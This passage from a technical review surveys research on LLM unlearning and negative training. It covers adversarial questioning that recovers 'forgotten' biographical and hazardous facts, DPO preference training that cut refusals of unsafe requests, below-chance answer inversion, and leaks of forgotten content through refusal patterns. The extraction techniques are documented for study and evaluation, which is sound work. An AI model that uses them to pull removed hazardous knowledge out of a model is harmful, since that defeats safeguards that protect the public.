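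Label-smoothed ascent, from Pang and colleagues, keeps the original unbounded loss and tries to steer it. Each forget example comes with $K-1$ "normal" examples, which are either similar questions from the retain set or harmless text written by GPT-4o-mini. Plain ascent gives the forget example a coefficient of −1 and the normal ones 0, where a negative coefficient means unlearning and a positive one means learning. A smoothing rate $r$ changes these to

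$$-\left(1-\frac{K-1}{K}r\right) \quad\text{and}\quad -\frac{r}{K}.$$

With $K=5$ and $r=-1$, the forget example gets −1.8 and each of the four normal examples gets +0.2. A negative rate therefore pushes the target down harder while teaching the model the nearby normal examples. A positive rate weakens the push on the target and pushes the normal examples down slightly.

The best rate varied by model. On the two-author task, it raised forget quality from 0.05 to 0.40 for OPT-2.7B, but gave no improvement for Llama-2-7B when the normal examples came from the retain set. Using text from GPT-4o-mini instead raised Llama-2-7B's forget quality to 0.27, but worked less well than retain-set examples for Phi-1.5B.

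Label smoothing did not reliably prevent collapse either. After OPT-2.7B had unlearned a Harry Potter book, its perplexity on ordinary text rose from 16 to at least 670,000 at the best-performing rates. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. On the MUSE news articles, smoothing raised the score for retained knowledge from 0 to only 1.95.

### Recovering the biographies by questioning

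Gupta and colleagues, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, tested how well unlearning holds up when someone keeps changing the question. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all 200 TOFU authors and applied six unlearning methods to it. Two of these work through the prompt without changing the weights. Their forget quality fell below 0.01 when the task was to forget 20 authors, so the researchers excluded them from the next stage.

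The four remaining methods were NPO, SimNPO, AltPO and representation misdirection (RMU). AltPO also trains the model on plausible alternative answers, and RMU scrambles the model's internal activations on target text. For the two-author task, the researchers asked each model all 40 questions in eight styles, including role-play, appeals to authority, multiple choice and text completion. One language model wrote the prompts and revised those that failed. Another, fine-tuned on TOFU, scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the reference answer it revealed, and a prompt succeeded if its reply scored above 0.2.

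| Unlearning method | Forget quality | Success rate, all styles | Success rate, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 47.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 50.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 45.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 70.0% |
| None | – | 87.5% | – |

The three methods with forget quality above 0.91 lowered the success rate by only 12 to 15 percentage points, and RMU lowered it by 3. Some of the recovered answers could not have been guesses. For example, the NPO model reproduced word for word a sentence about how an author's writing drew on his father's artistic skills and his mother's expertise in sociology.

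Other answers are much easier to guess. In the study's main example, a SimNPO model correctly states that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which the surname suggests. A model that had never trained on these authors could get that right, and would also often guess an author's gender. The most useful comparison would therefore be with the retrained reference model's success rate, because the 87.5% shows only how far unlearning moved the model from its starting point, not how much it still knew.

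The scoring is uncertain too. One researcher checked ten replies without seeing the automatic scores and agreed with seven decisions. In one disagreement, the SimNPO model's reply described an author's parents as an architect and a journalist when they were a florist and a game developer, but the judge model scored it 0.74. Another wrong answer scored just above the threshold, and a correct one scored 0.19, just below it.

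Across all 1,280 replies, the judge's scores correlated with ROUGE-L ($r = 0.92$), which Gupta and colleagues take as support for the judge. This support is weaker than it seems because NPO tends to produce wrong answers in the usual format, which share most of their words with the right ones.

Translating the questions recovered far less. The researchers put them into German, French, Spanish, Hindi, Chinese, Arabic and Japanese without adversarial wording, and only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) passed a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3. German had the highest rate, at 10%, while no replies passed in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. The researchers tested only the four unlearned models on these questions, so the low rate may mean that the model could not answer questions about the fictional authors in those languages even before unlearning, having learned about them in English.

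The questioning procedure follows *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), which used a stricter judge and all 400 questions of the 20-author task. *REBEL* tested a smaller Llama model, with up to 4,220 prompts per question. Plain questions recovered 4.75% of the answers after NPO and 2% after SimNPO, while adaptive questioning recovered 36.25% and 60%. Conventional forgetting scores did not show this difference between the two methods. On a sample of biosecurity questions from WMDP, the order reversed, with 60% for NPO and 33% for SimNPO.

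These rates are probably closer to genuine recovery than those of Gupta and colleagues, since partial hints did not count. But the model that wrote the prompts could see the hidden answer, so some prompts may have contained clues to it. Running the same prompts on a model that had never learned the facts would show how much this affects the rates. That comparison is simpler with a fixed set of prompts, such as the one *Cascade* (2026) describes for the same 400 questions. It has 11 prompts per question, ranging from the original wording to paraphrases and partial clues.

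### Key words and the limits of a bounded loss

Long adaptive searches may not be necessary. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) measured how much each word of a question contributed to the answer by deleting the word and recording the change in the answer's probability. After NPO with a retain loss on news articles, the most influential words stayed largely the same in 81% of the questions the model still answered correctly, but in only 24% of those it now got wrong.

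This suggested that the model might have stopped using the cue without losing the fact. Zhang and colleagues added a short phrase stressing the key words to each failed question, and always took the model's most likely output. Averaged over six unlearning methods, the change recovered 51% of the lost answers on news articles, 31% on Harry Potter and 54% on WMDP biosecurity questions. For NPO with a retain loss, the figures were 73%, 27% and 49%.

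The researchers chose the key words with the help of the original model and tried several combinations for each question. Repeated attempts inflate scores on multiple-choice tests, because three random guesses among four options include the right one 58% of the time. The news results are stronger evidence because those questions ask for details, such as the size of a pay rise, that a model is much less likely to get right by chance. Zhang and colleagues did not test TOFU, but they found, as the TOFU studies did, that a different prompt can bring back answers that seemed lost.

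The form of the NPO loss helps to explain this. The loss depends only on the probability of the listed answers to the listed questions, so it does not penalise giving the same fact in reply to a different question. Because the loss is bounded, its gradient fades as that probability falls, and together with a retain loss this usually prevents collapse. But the updates still have the direction of gradient ascent, and once they fade, the model can still produce the fact in any other way they have not already disrupted.

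## Refusal training that made models refuse less

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, and both ended up refusing far fewer of them. This is the clearest measured case of inversion, and it happened even though DPO, unlike NPO, gives the model an answer to prefer as well as one to reject, which ought to make it safer than training that only makes answers less likely.

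### A loss that depends only on a gap

People or another model judge which answer in each DPO pair is better. Let $m = \log\pi_\theta(a^+ \mid q) - \log\pi_\theta(a^- \mid q)$ be the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, and $m_0$ the same gap in the frozen starting model. The DPO loss from the previous section then becomes

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(\beta(m-m_0)\big).$$

The loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. If the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 20 and the rejected answer's by 60, the gap grows by 40. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss then drops from 6.9 to 0.2, even though the preferred answer becomes about 500 million times less likely.

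Razin and colleagues call it likelihood displacement when the preferred answers' average log-probability falls while the loss improves. It is benign if the lost probability goes to answers that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones, such as answers with the opposite meaning. Many papers have observed this fall. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) describes it as a tendency to drive the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answers towards zero.

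### One prompt and one token

To rule out complicated explanations, Razin and colleagues trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt asked whether the model would say a given statement. After light ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 such prompts, they ran 100 steps of DPO on one of them. They repeated this ten times for each pair of answers and kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step.

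| Model | Preferred, rejected | Largest fall in preferred token | Tokens with a different meaning that gained | Main gains by step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes | other spellings of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah | No |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never | Sure |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none | other spellings of "yes" |

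In OLMo-1B, "Yes" had gained in all eight retained runs by the fifth step, by 0.40 on average. The swing didn't last, and by step 25 a lower-case "no" with a leading space, which the model treats as a separate token, had gained 0.90. Much of the fall from 0.85 to 0.01, the largest between any two steps, is therefore a change of spelling.

The preliminary fine-tuning also mattered. Without it, the largest fall in OLMo-1B was only 0.13, and no token with the opposite meaning rose noticeably, but in Gemma-2B "Yes" gained 0.40 by the fifth step in seven of ten runs.

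### Fewer refusals after training to refuse

For the safety experiment, Razin and colleagues chose Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two open chat models that already refused most unsafe requests. They took about 370 requests from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe prompts, and had each model write two answers to every request. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the preferred answer. If both had the same label, the preferred answer was the one rated higher by a reward model, which scores the quality of answers.

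One pass of DPO over these pairs cut the refusal rate on the same requests from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusals of held-out requests fell by similar amounts. Before training, Llama had twice declined to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme; afterwards it wrote one. The training did not reward helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and usefulness does not explain the drop.

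In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so the training mostly taught the model to prefer one refusal to another, much as it had taught OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never". Some of the remaining pairs contained two harmful answers, and there DPO directly favoured one of them. Those harmful pairs cannot fully explain the drop in refusals, because training on the refusal pairs alone lowered the refusal rate as much as training on the full set. Razin and colleagues also tried pairing refusals with harmful answers, using answers from a range of other models that people had labelled. With these pairs, the preferred answers became more likely and refusals did not drop.

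The size of the effect depends heavily on the training settings. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Gemma experiment with a learning rate one fifth as large. DPO then lowered the refusal rate only from 80.5% to 77.0%, and the model refused just one fewer of the 65 held-out requests. In other settings DPO works as intended. *MCP Safety Training* (2025) used 4,410 pairs to teach models to refuse disguised attacks through software tools. Refusals rose in most models, although the best of them still failed a strict refusal test on two-thirds of the attacks.

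### Why similar answers cause it

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers $h$, called the hidden embedding. Each token $v$ has its own list $W_v$, and the token's score is the inner product $W_v \cdot h$, calculated by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. When the answers are single tokens, a DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $W_{+} - W_{-}$, the preferred token's list minus the rejected one's. If the two tokens are similar, most of what their lists share cancels, and $h$ moves in the direction of the remaining difference.

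Suppose the first entry stands for negation and the second for a neutral tone, with "No" at (2, 1), "Never" at (3, −1) and "Yes" at (−2, 1). The direction is then (−1, 2). Each unit step along it leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 5 and raises that of "Yes" by 4. If the probabilities of "No", "Never" and "Yes" start at 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20, a step of size 0.5 changes them to 0.32, 0.004 and 0.68. "No" is now 85 times as likely as "Never", up from 7 times, so the loss has improved, but the most likely answer is now "Yes".

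This example holds the token lists fixed, but real training also changes them, which favours the preferred token. Razin and colleagues prove that if training changes the token lists but not $h$, the preferred token in a one-token pair never loses probability. Ren and Sutherland derived the squeezing effect under the same restriction, so squeezing alone cannot explain why preferred answers become less likely.

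For longer answers the hidden embedding changes at every position. Let $S^+$ be the sum of the embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and $S^-$ the same sum for the rejected answer. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

$$\text{CHES} = S^+ \cdot S^- - \lVert S^+ \rVert^2.$$

In words, it is the overlap between the two answers' internal representations minus the overlap of the preferred answer with itself. The first term approximates how much the preferred answer's probability falls when training pushes the rejected answer down, and the second approximates how much it rises when training pushes the preferred answer up. The exact formula gives every pair of positions its own coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues set all the coefficients to 1 because, on average, more than 69% were positive in the models and datasets they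 checked.

The simplified score predicted displacement well. The researchers took groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, at five levels of the score and trained on each group separately. The higher the score, the more probability the preferred answers lost, and in the lowest group they gained probability. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, was not a useful predictor.

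### Filtering pairs and softening the push

Longer rejected answers tend to get higher CHES scores, so for the refusal data Razin and colleagues divided the first term by the product of the two answers' lengths and the second by the square of the preferred answer's length. They then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, about 18 in all. Training on these pairs raised refusal rates above their starting level. The alternative, adding an ordinary supervised loss on the preferred answers, also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less, even though the researchers had chosen the strength of that loss to maximise them.

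The two methods rank differently by the log-probability of the preferred answers. It rose by 20 for Gemma and 29 for Llama with the supervised loss, but fell by 46 and 28 after filtering. Filtering therefore did not stop displacement, and the lost probability probably went to other refusals. The filtered runs also used far less training data, which could explain a smaller drop in refusals but hardly a rise.

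Luo and colleagues tested a milder filter, which removed half the pairs, and combined it with sharpness-aware minimization. This method shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. It favours solutions where small changes in the weights have little effect on the loss. Their version shifts only the output layer and adds 2 to 3% to training time.

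| Gemma-2B-IT | Refusals, training requests | Refusals, held-out requests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.5% | 72.3% |
| DPO | 77.0% | 70.8% |
| DPO, sharpness-aware | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| DPO, CHES filter | 84.6% | 78.5% |
| DPO, both | 93.2% | 87.7% |

The combination clearly helped, but sharpness-aware training alone produced only two more refusals on held-out prompts than the starting model. The theoretical support for sharpness-aware training is also narrower than Luo and colleagues suggest. They treat squeezing and displacement as one phenomenon and analyse it with fixed features, but under that assumption the probability of the preferred token in a one-token pair cannot fall.

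Other proposals weaken the push on the rejected answer, as NPO does. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the rejected answer's influence, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reduces its contribution during training. *GAW-PO* (2026) weakens the push only on tokens where it appears to interfere with preferred behaviour. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) scales the push by the average log-probability of the rejected answer's tokens, much like SimNPO's weighting. Its two-stage method beat plain DPO on image captioning with a 72-billion-parameter model.

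### When negative examples help

Training against bad answers can also work very well. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had models attempt 7,500 mathematics problems eight times each and penalised wrong answers without rewarding right ones. Qwen3-4B then solved 94.0% of test problems at the first attempt, about as many as in its slower "thinking" mode (94.5%). Rewarding only right answers improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's first-attempt accuracy but narrowed its range of answers, so with more than eight attempts it solved fewer problems than before training.

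Two features of this set-up kept it from collapsing as gradient ascent does. First, in the loss that Zhu and colleagues analyse, the push on a token's score has size $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.01 at a probability of 1%, compared with 0.99 for gradient ascent. Second, the model itself generated the wrong answers during training, so an answer that had become rare seldom appeared again. Because the model already gave the right answers a fair probability, most of the probability that the wrong answers lost went to the right ones.

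Some of the other favourable evidence does not involve lowering the probability of answers. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trained one copy of Mistral-7B on right answers to school science questions and another on wrong ones, both in the ordinary way. Choosing the option with the largest difference between the two copies' log-likelihoods gave 81.2% accuracy, against 66.3% for the first copy alone. Plausible wrong answers helped most. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) reports that fine-tuning towards flawed chains of reasoning improved performance on unfamiliar tasks more than fine-tuning towards correct ones. Both results suggest that wrong answers carry useful information, but they do not show that lowering an answer's probability is safe.

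Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, examined the half of the DPO loss that pushes down rejected answers. At checkpoints throughout training, they measured whether each half of the loss was moving the model towards the answers it would eventually give. On prompts unlike the training data, the preferred half did so early on and the rejected half later. The rejected half initially pulled the other way, but removing it from that early phase lowered the model's win rate. It therefore seems to restrain the preferred half at first, and deleting it to remedy displacement can make the model worse.

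### What carries over to unlearning

Gradient ascent and NPO have no preferred answer, so likelihood displacement in the strict sense cannot occur in them. Like DPO, they push down the rejected answer, but they have no upward push on a preferred answer to counteract it. In the three-token example, an ascent step of the same size against "Never" alone leaves "No" at 0.10 and "Yes" at 0.89, a worse inversion than the one DPO produced. A retain loss supplies an upward push, but normally on answers to other questions. The findings on DPO apply more directly to unlearning methods that train towards a replacement answer, especially if the replacement closely resembles the target.

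The refusal experiment is probably a better guide to removing behaviours than to deleting facts. A coherent reply to an unsafe request mostly either refuses or complies, so probability taken from refusals tends to go to compliance. When a model is trained to forget a novelist's birthplace, the lost probability could instead spread harmlessly over many wrong answers.

Similar representations can even help unlearning. If a paraphrase of the target has nearly the same embeddings as the wording in the forget set, lowering the probability of one should lower the probability of the other. The same overlap puts similar material in the retain set at risk. A developer could try to measure that risk by comparing forget and retain examples with a score like CHES, but Razin and colleagues tested CHES only on preference pairs.

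Wang and colleagues also applied their measurement to NPO, on the ten-author TOFU task with two small Llama models. At every checkpoint, the updates moved the model towards the answers it eventually gave, although the loss specified only what to avoid. Some movement of this kind is inevitable, since nothing else in the objective changes the model. Its steadiness suggests that NPO implicitly steers the model towards particular answers from early on, but the measurement cannot show whether those answers are harmless guesses or paraphrases of the target.

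## Correct answers pushed down the ranking

A model that never learned a subject should get about 25% of four-option questions right by guessing. A model that scores 0% is avoiding the correct answers, which requires information about which ones are correct, so the lower score does not show more thorough forgetting. This avoidance is a form of inversion, like the opposite answers that preference training produced, and it can leave the targeted knowledge easy to recover.

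### The least-likely rule

Anyone who can see the probability a model gives to each option, such as someone who has downloaded the weights, can rank the options from most to least likely. Let $p_r$ be the share of questions in which the correct option has rank $r$, so ordinary accuracy is $p_1$. With four options and $p_4 = 0.8$, always choosing the least likely option scores 80%, even if the model's own accuracy is zero.

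Low accuracy doesn't guarantee such a large leak. Someone who rejects the model's first choice and guesses among the other three options is right $(1-p_1)/3$ of the time. This is 33% when accuracy is 0% and 30% when it is 10%, only slightly better than the 25% from guessing among all four. The leak becomes large when the correct options are concentrated at one rank, so a test for inversion needs the share of correct options at each of the four ranks.

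Gradient ascent can push an answer to the bottom of the ranking. In the earlier four-option example, a memorised answer that started at a probability of 0.60 fell to third place after three steps and to last place, at 0.02, after a fourth. NPO has no built-in stopping point in the middle of the ranking either, because the strength of its push depends on how far the answer's probability has fallen, not on its rank.

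A score slightly below 25% may be due to chance. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) calculates that guessing on about 184 questions has a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points, and so counts any score up to 35% as forgotten. By the same calculation, scores down to about 15% are consistent with guessing. The baseline can also differ from 25%, since the longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP's biosecurity questions, according to *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024).

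### A rank test on image-and-text models

Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, tested for this failure, which they call anti-knowledge. Their models take images as well as text, so the results may not carry over to text-only models. When a model has to choose an option and cannot refuse, they want it not to consistently rank the correct option first or last, and its ranking should give no usable signal when the options are reordered. They also want the model to admit that it doesn't know the forgotten facts, while still answering other questions normally. They call this combination "honest ignorance".

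The test bed, MLLMU-Bench, contains profiles of 500 fictitious people, each with a photograph, a biography and a set of questions. The researchers fine-tuned three models on these profiles and, in the main experiment, applied unlearning to 5% of the profiles. Their method, forget-aware self-distillation (FASD), uses a frozen copy of the starting model as a teacher and has two channels for forgetting.

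The knowledge channel applies an NPO-style loss only to the words that carry the fact. If the answer is a sentence giving someone's name as Jasper Norwood, the loss lowers the probability of the name and ignores the rest of the sentence.

The behaviour channel trains a replacement response. The model writes eight answers to each question about a forgotten person. The frozen copy, with an added instruction that it has no information about the person, assigns probabilities to every next token in those answers. Training moves the model towards these probabilities. Even with the instruction, the copy tends to complete a name that the model has begun to write, so FASD first sets the copy's probabilities for the target tokens to zero. A further loss preserves answers about everyone else, using a frozen copy that has the right answer in its prompt.

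Chen and colleagues compared FASD with two controls that leave the weights unchanged. One adds an instruction to reply "I don't know". The other, steering, adds a fixed direction to the model's internal activations. They calculated this direction from the difference between the model's normal and refusing states. The table gives Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on 120 questions about people it was meant to forget.

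| | Refusal allowed | Refusal not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 61.7% | 64.2% |
| Instruction to refuse | 0% | 43.3% |
| Steering | 0% | 45.8% |
| FASD | 5.0% | 15.8% |

Both controls look perfect in the first column, but they only masked the target. FASD's 5.0% also comes mostly from refusals, since the model replied "I don't know" to 70% of the questions. The forced-choice ranks are more informative.

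| Rank of the correct option | Before unlearning | After FASD | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most likely) | 64.2% | 15.8% | 25% |
| 2 | 25.8% | 30.0% | 25% |
| 3 | 9.2% | 30.0% | 25% |
| 4 (least likely) | 0.8% | 24.2% | 25% |
| Mean rank | 1.47 | 2.63 | 2.5 |

Always choosing the option the model ranked least likely would score 24.2%, no better than guessing. Always choosing the second-ranked option, or always the third, would score 30.0%, the best result for a rule of this kind but still within the range of chance. The model ranked the correct option first in only 19 questions, compared with about 30 expected from guessing. A shortfall that large would occur by luck only about 1% of the time. But when the researchers rotated the options through all four positions, accuracy was 27.7%, so the shortfall probably came from a bias toward certain answer letters.

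This is good evidence against a large inversion, but 120 questions are too few to rule out a small one. A rule with a true accuracy of 33% could easily go undetected. The comparison also has no retrained reference model, so we can't tell from it how a model never trained on data about these people would rank the options.

Other results in the study make it less clear that FASD removed the target. After unlearning, accuracy was still 40.0% on reworded questions about altered photographs of the forgotten people, compared with 60.8% before. Accuracy was only 3.9% when the questions were reworded but the photographs were unchanged, so the altered photographs probably account for most of the difference between 3.9% and 40.0%.

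Chen and colleagues credit the knowledge channel with removing the answer, but it also needed the behaviour channel to do so. Forced-choice accuracy was 58.3%, close to its starting level, with the behaviour channel switched off, and 50.0% with the knowledge channel switched off. Without the loss that preserves other answers, accuracy fell to 8.3%, clearly below chance, and the model refused every question about the people it should have remembered.

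Gradient ascent and NPO did not produce anti-knowledge in this study. On Qwen3-VL-8B, gradient ascent lowered ordinary accuracy only from 61.7% to 52.5%, and NPO lowered it to 54.2%. On the other two models, the drops were between 1 and 8 points. The paper's appendix implies a different result for gradient ascent on the same task, with accuracy collapsing to roughly the level of guessing on both the forgotten people (22.5%) and the retained people (22.6%).

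### Below-chance scores in text models

Some text models do score well below 25%. *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (Lang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applied eight unlearning methods to two models and tested the resulting models on tens of thousands of questions about cyberattacks, so sampling error is negligible. Five of the 16 combinations scored below 20%. The table compares these five with the original models on the same questions, on computer science questions that unlearning should not have affected, and on the general exam MMLU. Fluency is the MT-Bench score, whose minimum is 1.

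| Model | Cyberattacks | Computer science | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 62.0% | 57.2% | 62.2% | 5.62 |
| Gradient ascent | 13.9% | 16.0% | 28.6% | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent, retain loss | 16.8% | 30.2% | 59.8% | 3.97 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 58.9% | 54.2% | 59.1% | 1.71 |
| Gradient ascent | 12.3% | 15.8% | 24.7% | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent, retain loss | 17.6% | 18.8% | 22.7% | 1.00 |
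| NPO | 9.8% | 17.5% | 25.5% | 1.00 |

Four of the five models had collapsed. A collapsed model can score below chance by writing text that names none of the options, which scores zero without showing what the model knows. That may have happened here, because these four models also scored only 16 to 19% on the computer science questions.

Llama-3-8B trained with gradient ascent and a retain loss is a better candidate for inversion because it kept most of its general ability and scored below chance only on the target. But rejecting its first choice and guessing among the rest would score just 28%. The correct options might be mostly ranked last, but Lang and colleagues did not measure ranks.

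Other methods leave scores close to chance. Liu and colleagues corrupt the prompt instead of retraining the model, and five models scored between 23 and 27% on WMDP with this method. The lowest score in their main experiments was 20.6%, on economics questions.

No text model in these experiments ranked the correct option last in most questions, so full inversion appears to be rare in text models. The evidence is thin, however, because most studies report only accuracy. Accuracy can also depend on whether researchers score the option's letter or its text, as *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found.

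Accuracy can also fall while the correct answer becomes more likely. *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026) applied gradient ascent to worked solutions in order to remove reasoning a model had learned through reinforcement learning. The solutions became less likely and the model solved fewer of the problems. But updating all the weights, which disrupted the reasoning that led to the final answers, also raised the average log-probability of the tokens in those answers by 0.975, equivalent to making each token about 2.7 times as likely.

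Yes-or-no questions have a similar problem. A model that always replies "Yes" gets half of a balanced set right, just as a guessing model does. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) therefore measures entropy, which is high when the two replies are about equally likely. In its experiments, models trained to obscure facts about a person tended to answer "Yes" to every question about that person when the obscuring was strong enough to protect privacy. Another method, DF-MCQ, reached an entropy of 0.65, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two options.

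### False "I don't know" answers

*Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognise their own ignorance by adding "I don't know" to WMDP's biosecurity questions, always as the fifth and last option, E. Models trained with gradient ascent, NPO and related methods chose that option far more often than other unlearned models.

The researchers then replaced "I don't know" with an irrelevant remark about liking the weather in California, and the same models chose it about as often as they had chosen "I don't know". When the position of the extra option varied at random, the effect disappeared, and both models chose the extra option at close to the 20% rate expected from guessing among five options. The NPO model chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the irrelevant remark 17.7%, while the SimNPO model chose them 20.8% and 19.9% of the time.

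The models therefore seemed to admit ignorance only because they preferred the last position. Gu and colleagues found that, when predicting the first token of the answer, the models gave very high scores to only a few tokens, some of them irrelevant. This looks like the squeezing effect, although the experiment did not isolate the cause. A model that chooses option E for this reason could still rank the other four options correctly, so choosing E is not evidence that it has lost the answer.

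Explicit refusals in ordinary conversation were not much more reliable. Models fine-tuned to say "I don't know" often refused the questions but still answered the multiple-choice versions correctly. Gu and colleagues also added refusal training to a model already trained with representation misdirection (RMU), which scrambles its activations on the target. The model refused 63.4% of questions at first, but it refused only 26.2% both then and when asked whether it was really sure it didn't know.

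The paper's own method, ReVa, steers activations towards a state associated with refusal instead of training on particular words. When it was applied after RMU, the initial refusal rate was 60.9%, and 45.4% counted as consistent refusals after the follow-up. The follow-up requires a "Yes" or "No" answer and counts "Yes" as a consistent refusal, so a model that tends to say "Yes" would look more consistent than it is.

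### Traces of what was removed

Even when the answer itself is gone, unusual behaviour can show that something was removed. The privacy measure in *MUSE* is designed to detect this. The benchmark's creators use a test based on the loss to compare forgotten passages with held-out passages that the model never saw. Its result, called the AUC, can be read here as the probability that a random forgotten passage looks less familiar to the model than a random held-out one. They then calculate

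$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

and accept values within 5% of zero. On the news articles, the AUC was close to 0 before unlearning, because the model found the forgotten articles more familiar almost every time. It was 0.47 for the retrained reference model.

Gradient ascent with a retain loss had a leakage of 108%, and NPO with a retain loss had 106%. These correspond to an AUC of about 0.97 or 0.98, so an outsider could identify the forgotten articles by their abnormally high loss almost as easily as by their low loss before unlearning. With a penalty for drifting from the original predictions, both methods had a leakage of about −96%, close to the original model's −99.8%. Plain gradient ascent came closest to zero, at 5.2%, but it had destroyed the model, which probably made the loss on the held-out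 articles just as high.

The direction of the failure depends on the data. On the Harry Potter books, every version of gradient ascent and NPO scored between −24% and −44%, which means the books still looked too familiar. *EvoMU* (2026) warns that results from the test behind these scores can vary greatly with the choice of passages, and *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that averages over random examples understate the leakage for the most vulnerable ones.

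An outsider who has both the original and unlearned models can learn more by comparing them. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) showed early on that this comparison could reveal that a deleted example had been in the training data better than the original model alone did. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison to separate forgotten, retained and never-seen data, and finds that unlearning can expose the retained data too.

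A model's refusals can reveal which questions it was trained to forget, even to someone without access to its probabilities or to the model from before unlearning. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) tried to recover these questions using only the model's written replies and a collection of retained questions. In the main experiments, with one forgotten person or pair of entities, they identified the right one in every setting. They then reconstructed between 86% and 95% of the forgotten questions, depending on the dataset.

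Revealing what a model was made to forget can be harmful even if the answers stay hidden. If a medical assistant answers most questions about a patient but refuses one about psychiatric care, the refusal suggests there was something to hide. Ordinary forgetting scores don't reveal this problem. In one set of NPO models, the replies shared no words with the forgotten answers, yet Au and colleagues recovered 96.1% of the questions.

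The reconstruction was less precise than these figures suggest. Between 32% and 42% of the questions it produced had not been in the forget set, and a question counted as a match even if it only shared a topic with one in the set. The forgotten people and organisations still appeared in the retained data, which makes a selective refusal easier to notice.

Methods that train a model to admit ignorance, such as FASD and ReVa, could leave the same kind of trace. The risk should be smaller if the model responds to forgotten facts exactly as it does to facts it never learned. LUNAR moves the activations for forgotten questions towards those for unknown ones, and Au and colleagues' results for it give this idea some support. On TOFU, they recovered 67% of the forgotten questions after LUNAR, 95% after NPO and all of them after DPO.

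## Scrambled activations in tests of hazardous knowledge

Gradient ascent, NPO and DPO all adjust the probability of particular answers. Representation misdirection (RMU) instead disrupts the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token and passes to the next layer. When a model trained with RMU processes text about a hazardous subject, its later layers receive something close to noise. The team that created the WMDP benchmark also developed RMU, and later papers often use it as a baseline on that benchmark.

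### A random target for one layer

The developer starts with two copies of the model, one frozen and one to train, and chooses a layer, a number $c$ and a random direction $u$ of length 1. In the definition given by *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), the entries of $u$ come from a uniform draw between 0 and 1. The direction then stays fixed throughout training. If $h(x)$ stands for the trained copy's activations at the chosen layer on a text $x$, and $h_0(x)$ for the frozen copy's, the loss is

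$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h(x) - h_0(x) \rVert^2 .$$

The first term pulls the activations on all forget text towards the same vector. The second keeps the activations on ordinary text where they were, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Li and colleagues found that updating only the chosen layer and the two before it was enough. The later layers keep their old weights but now receive input that they never received in training.

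The forget set consists of biology papers and passages about cyberattacks from the code-sharing site GitHub. It contains no WMDP questions, so a lower score on them means the effect has spread from documents to questions. The retain set is general encyclopedia text. Li and colleagues also collected retain sets on harmless biology and computing, but the method worked better with unrelated text, which did not restore the targeted knowledge.

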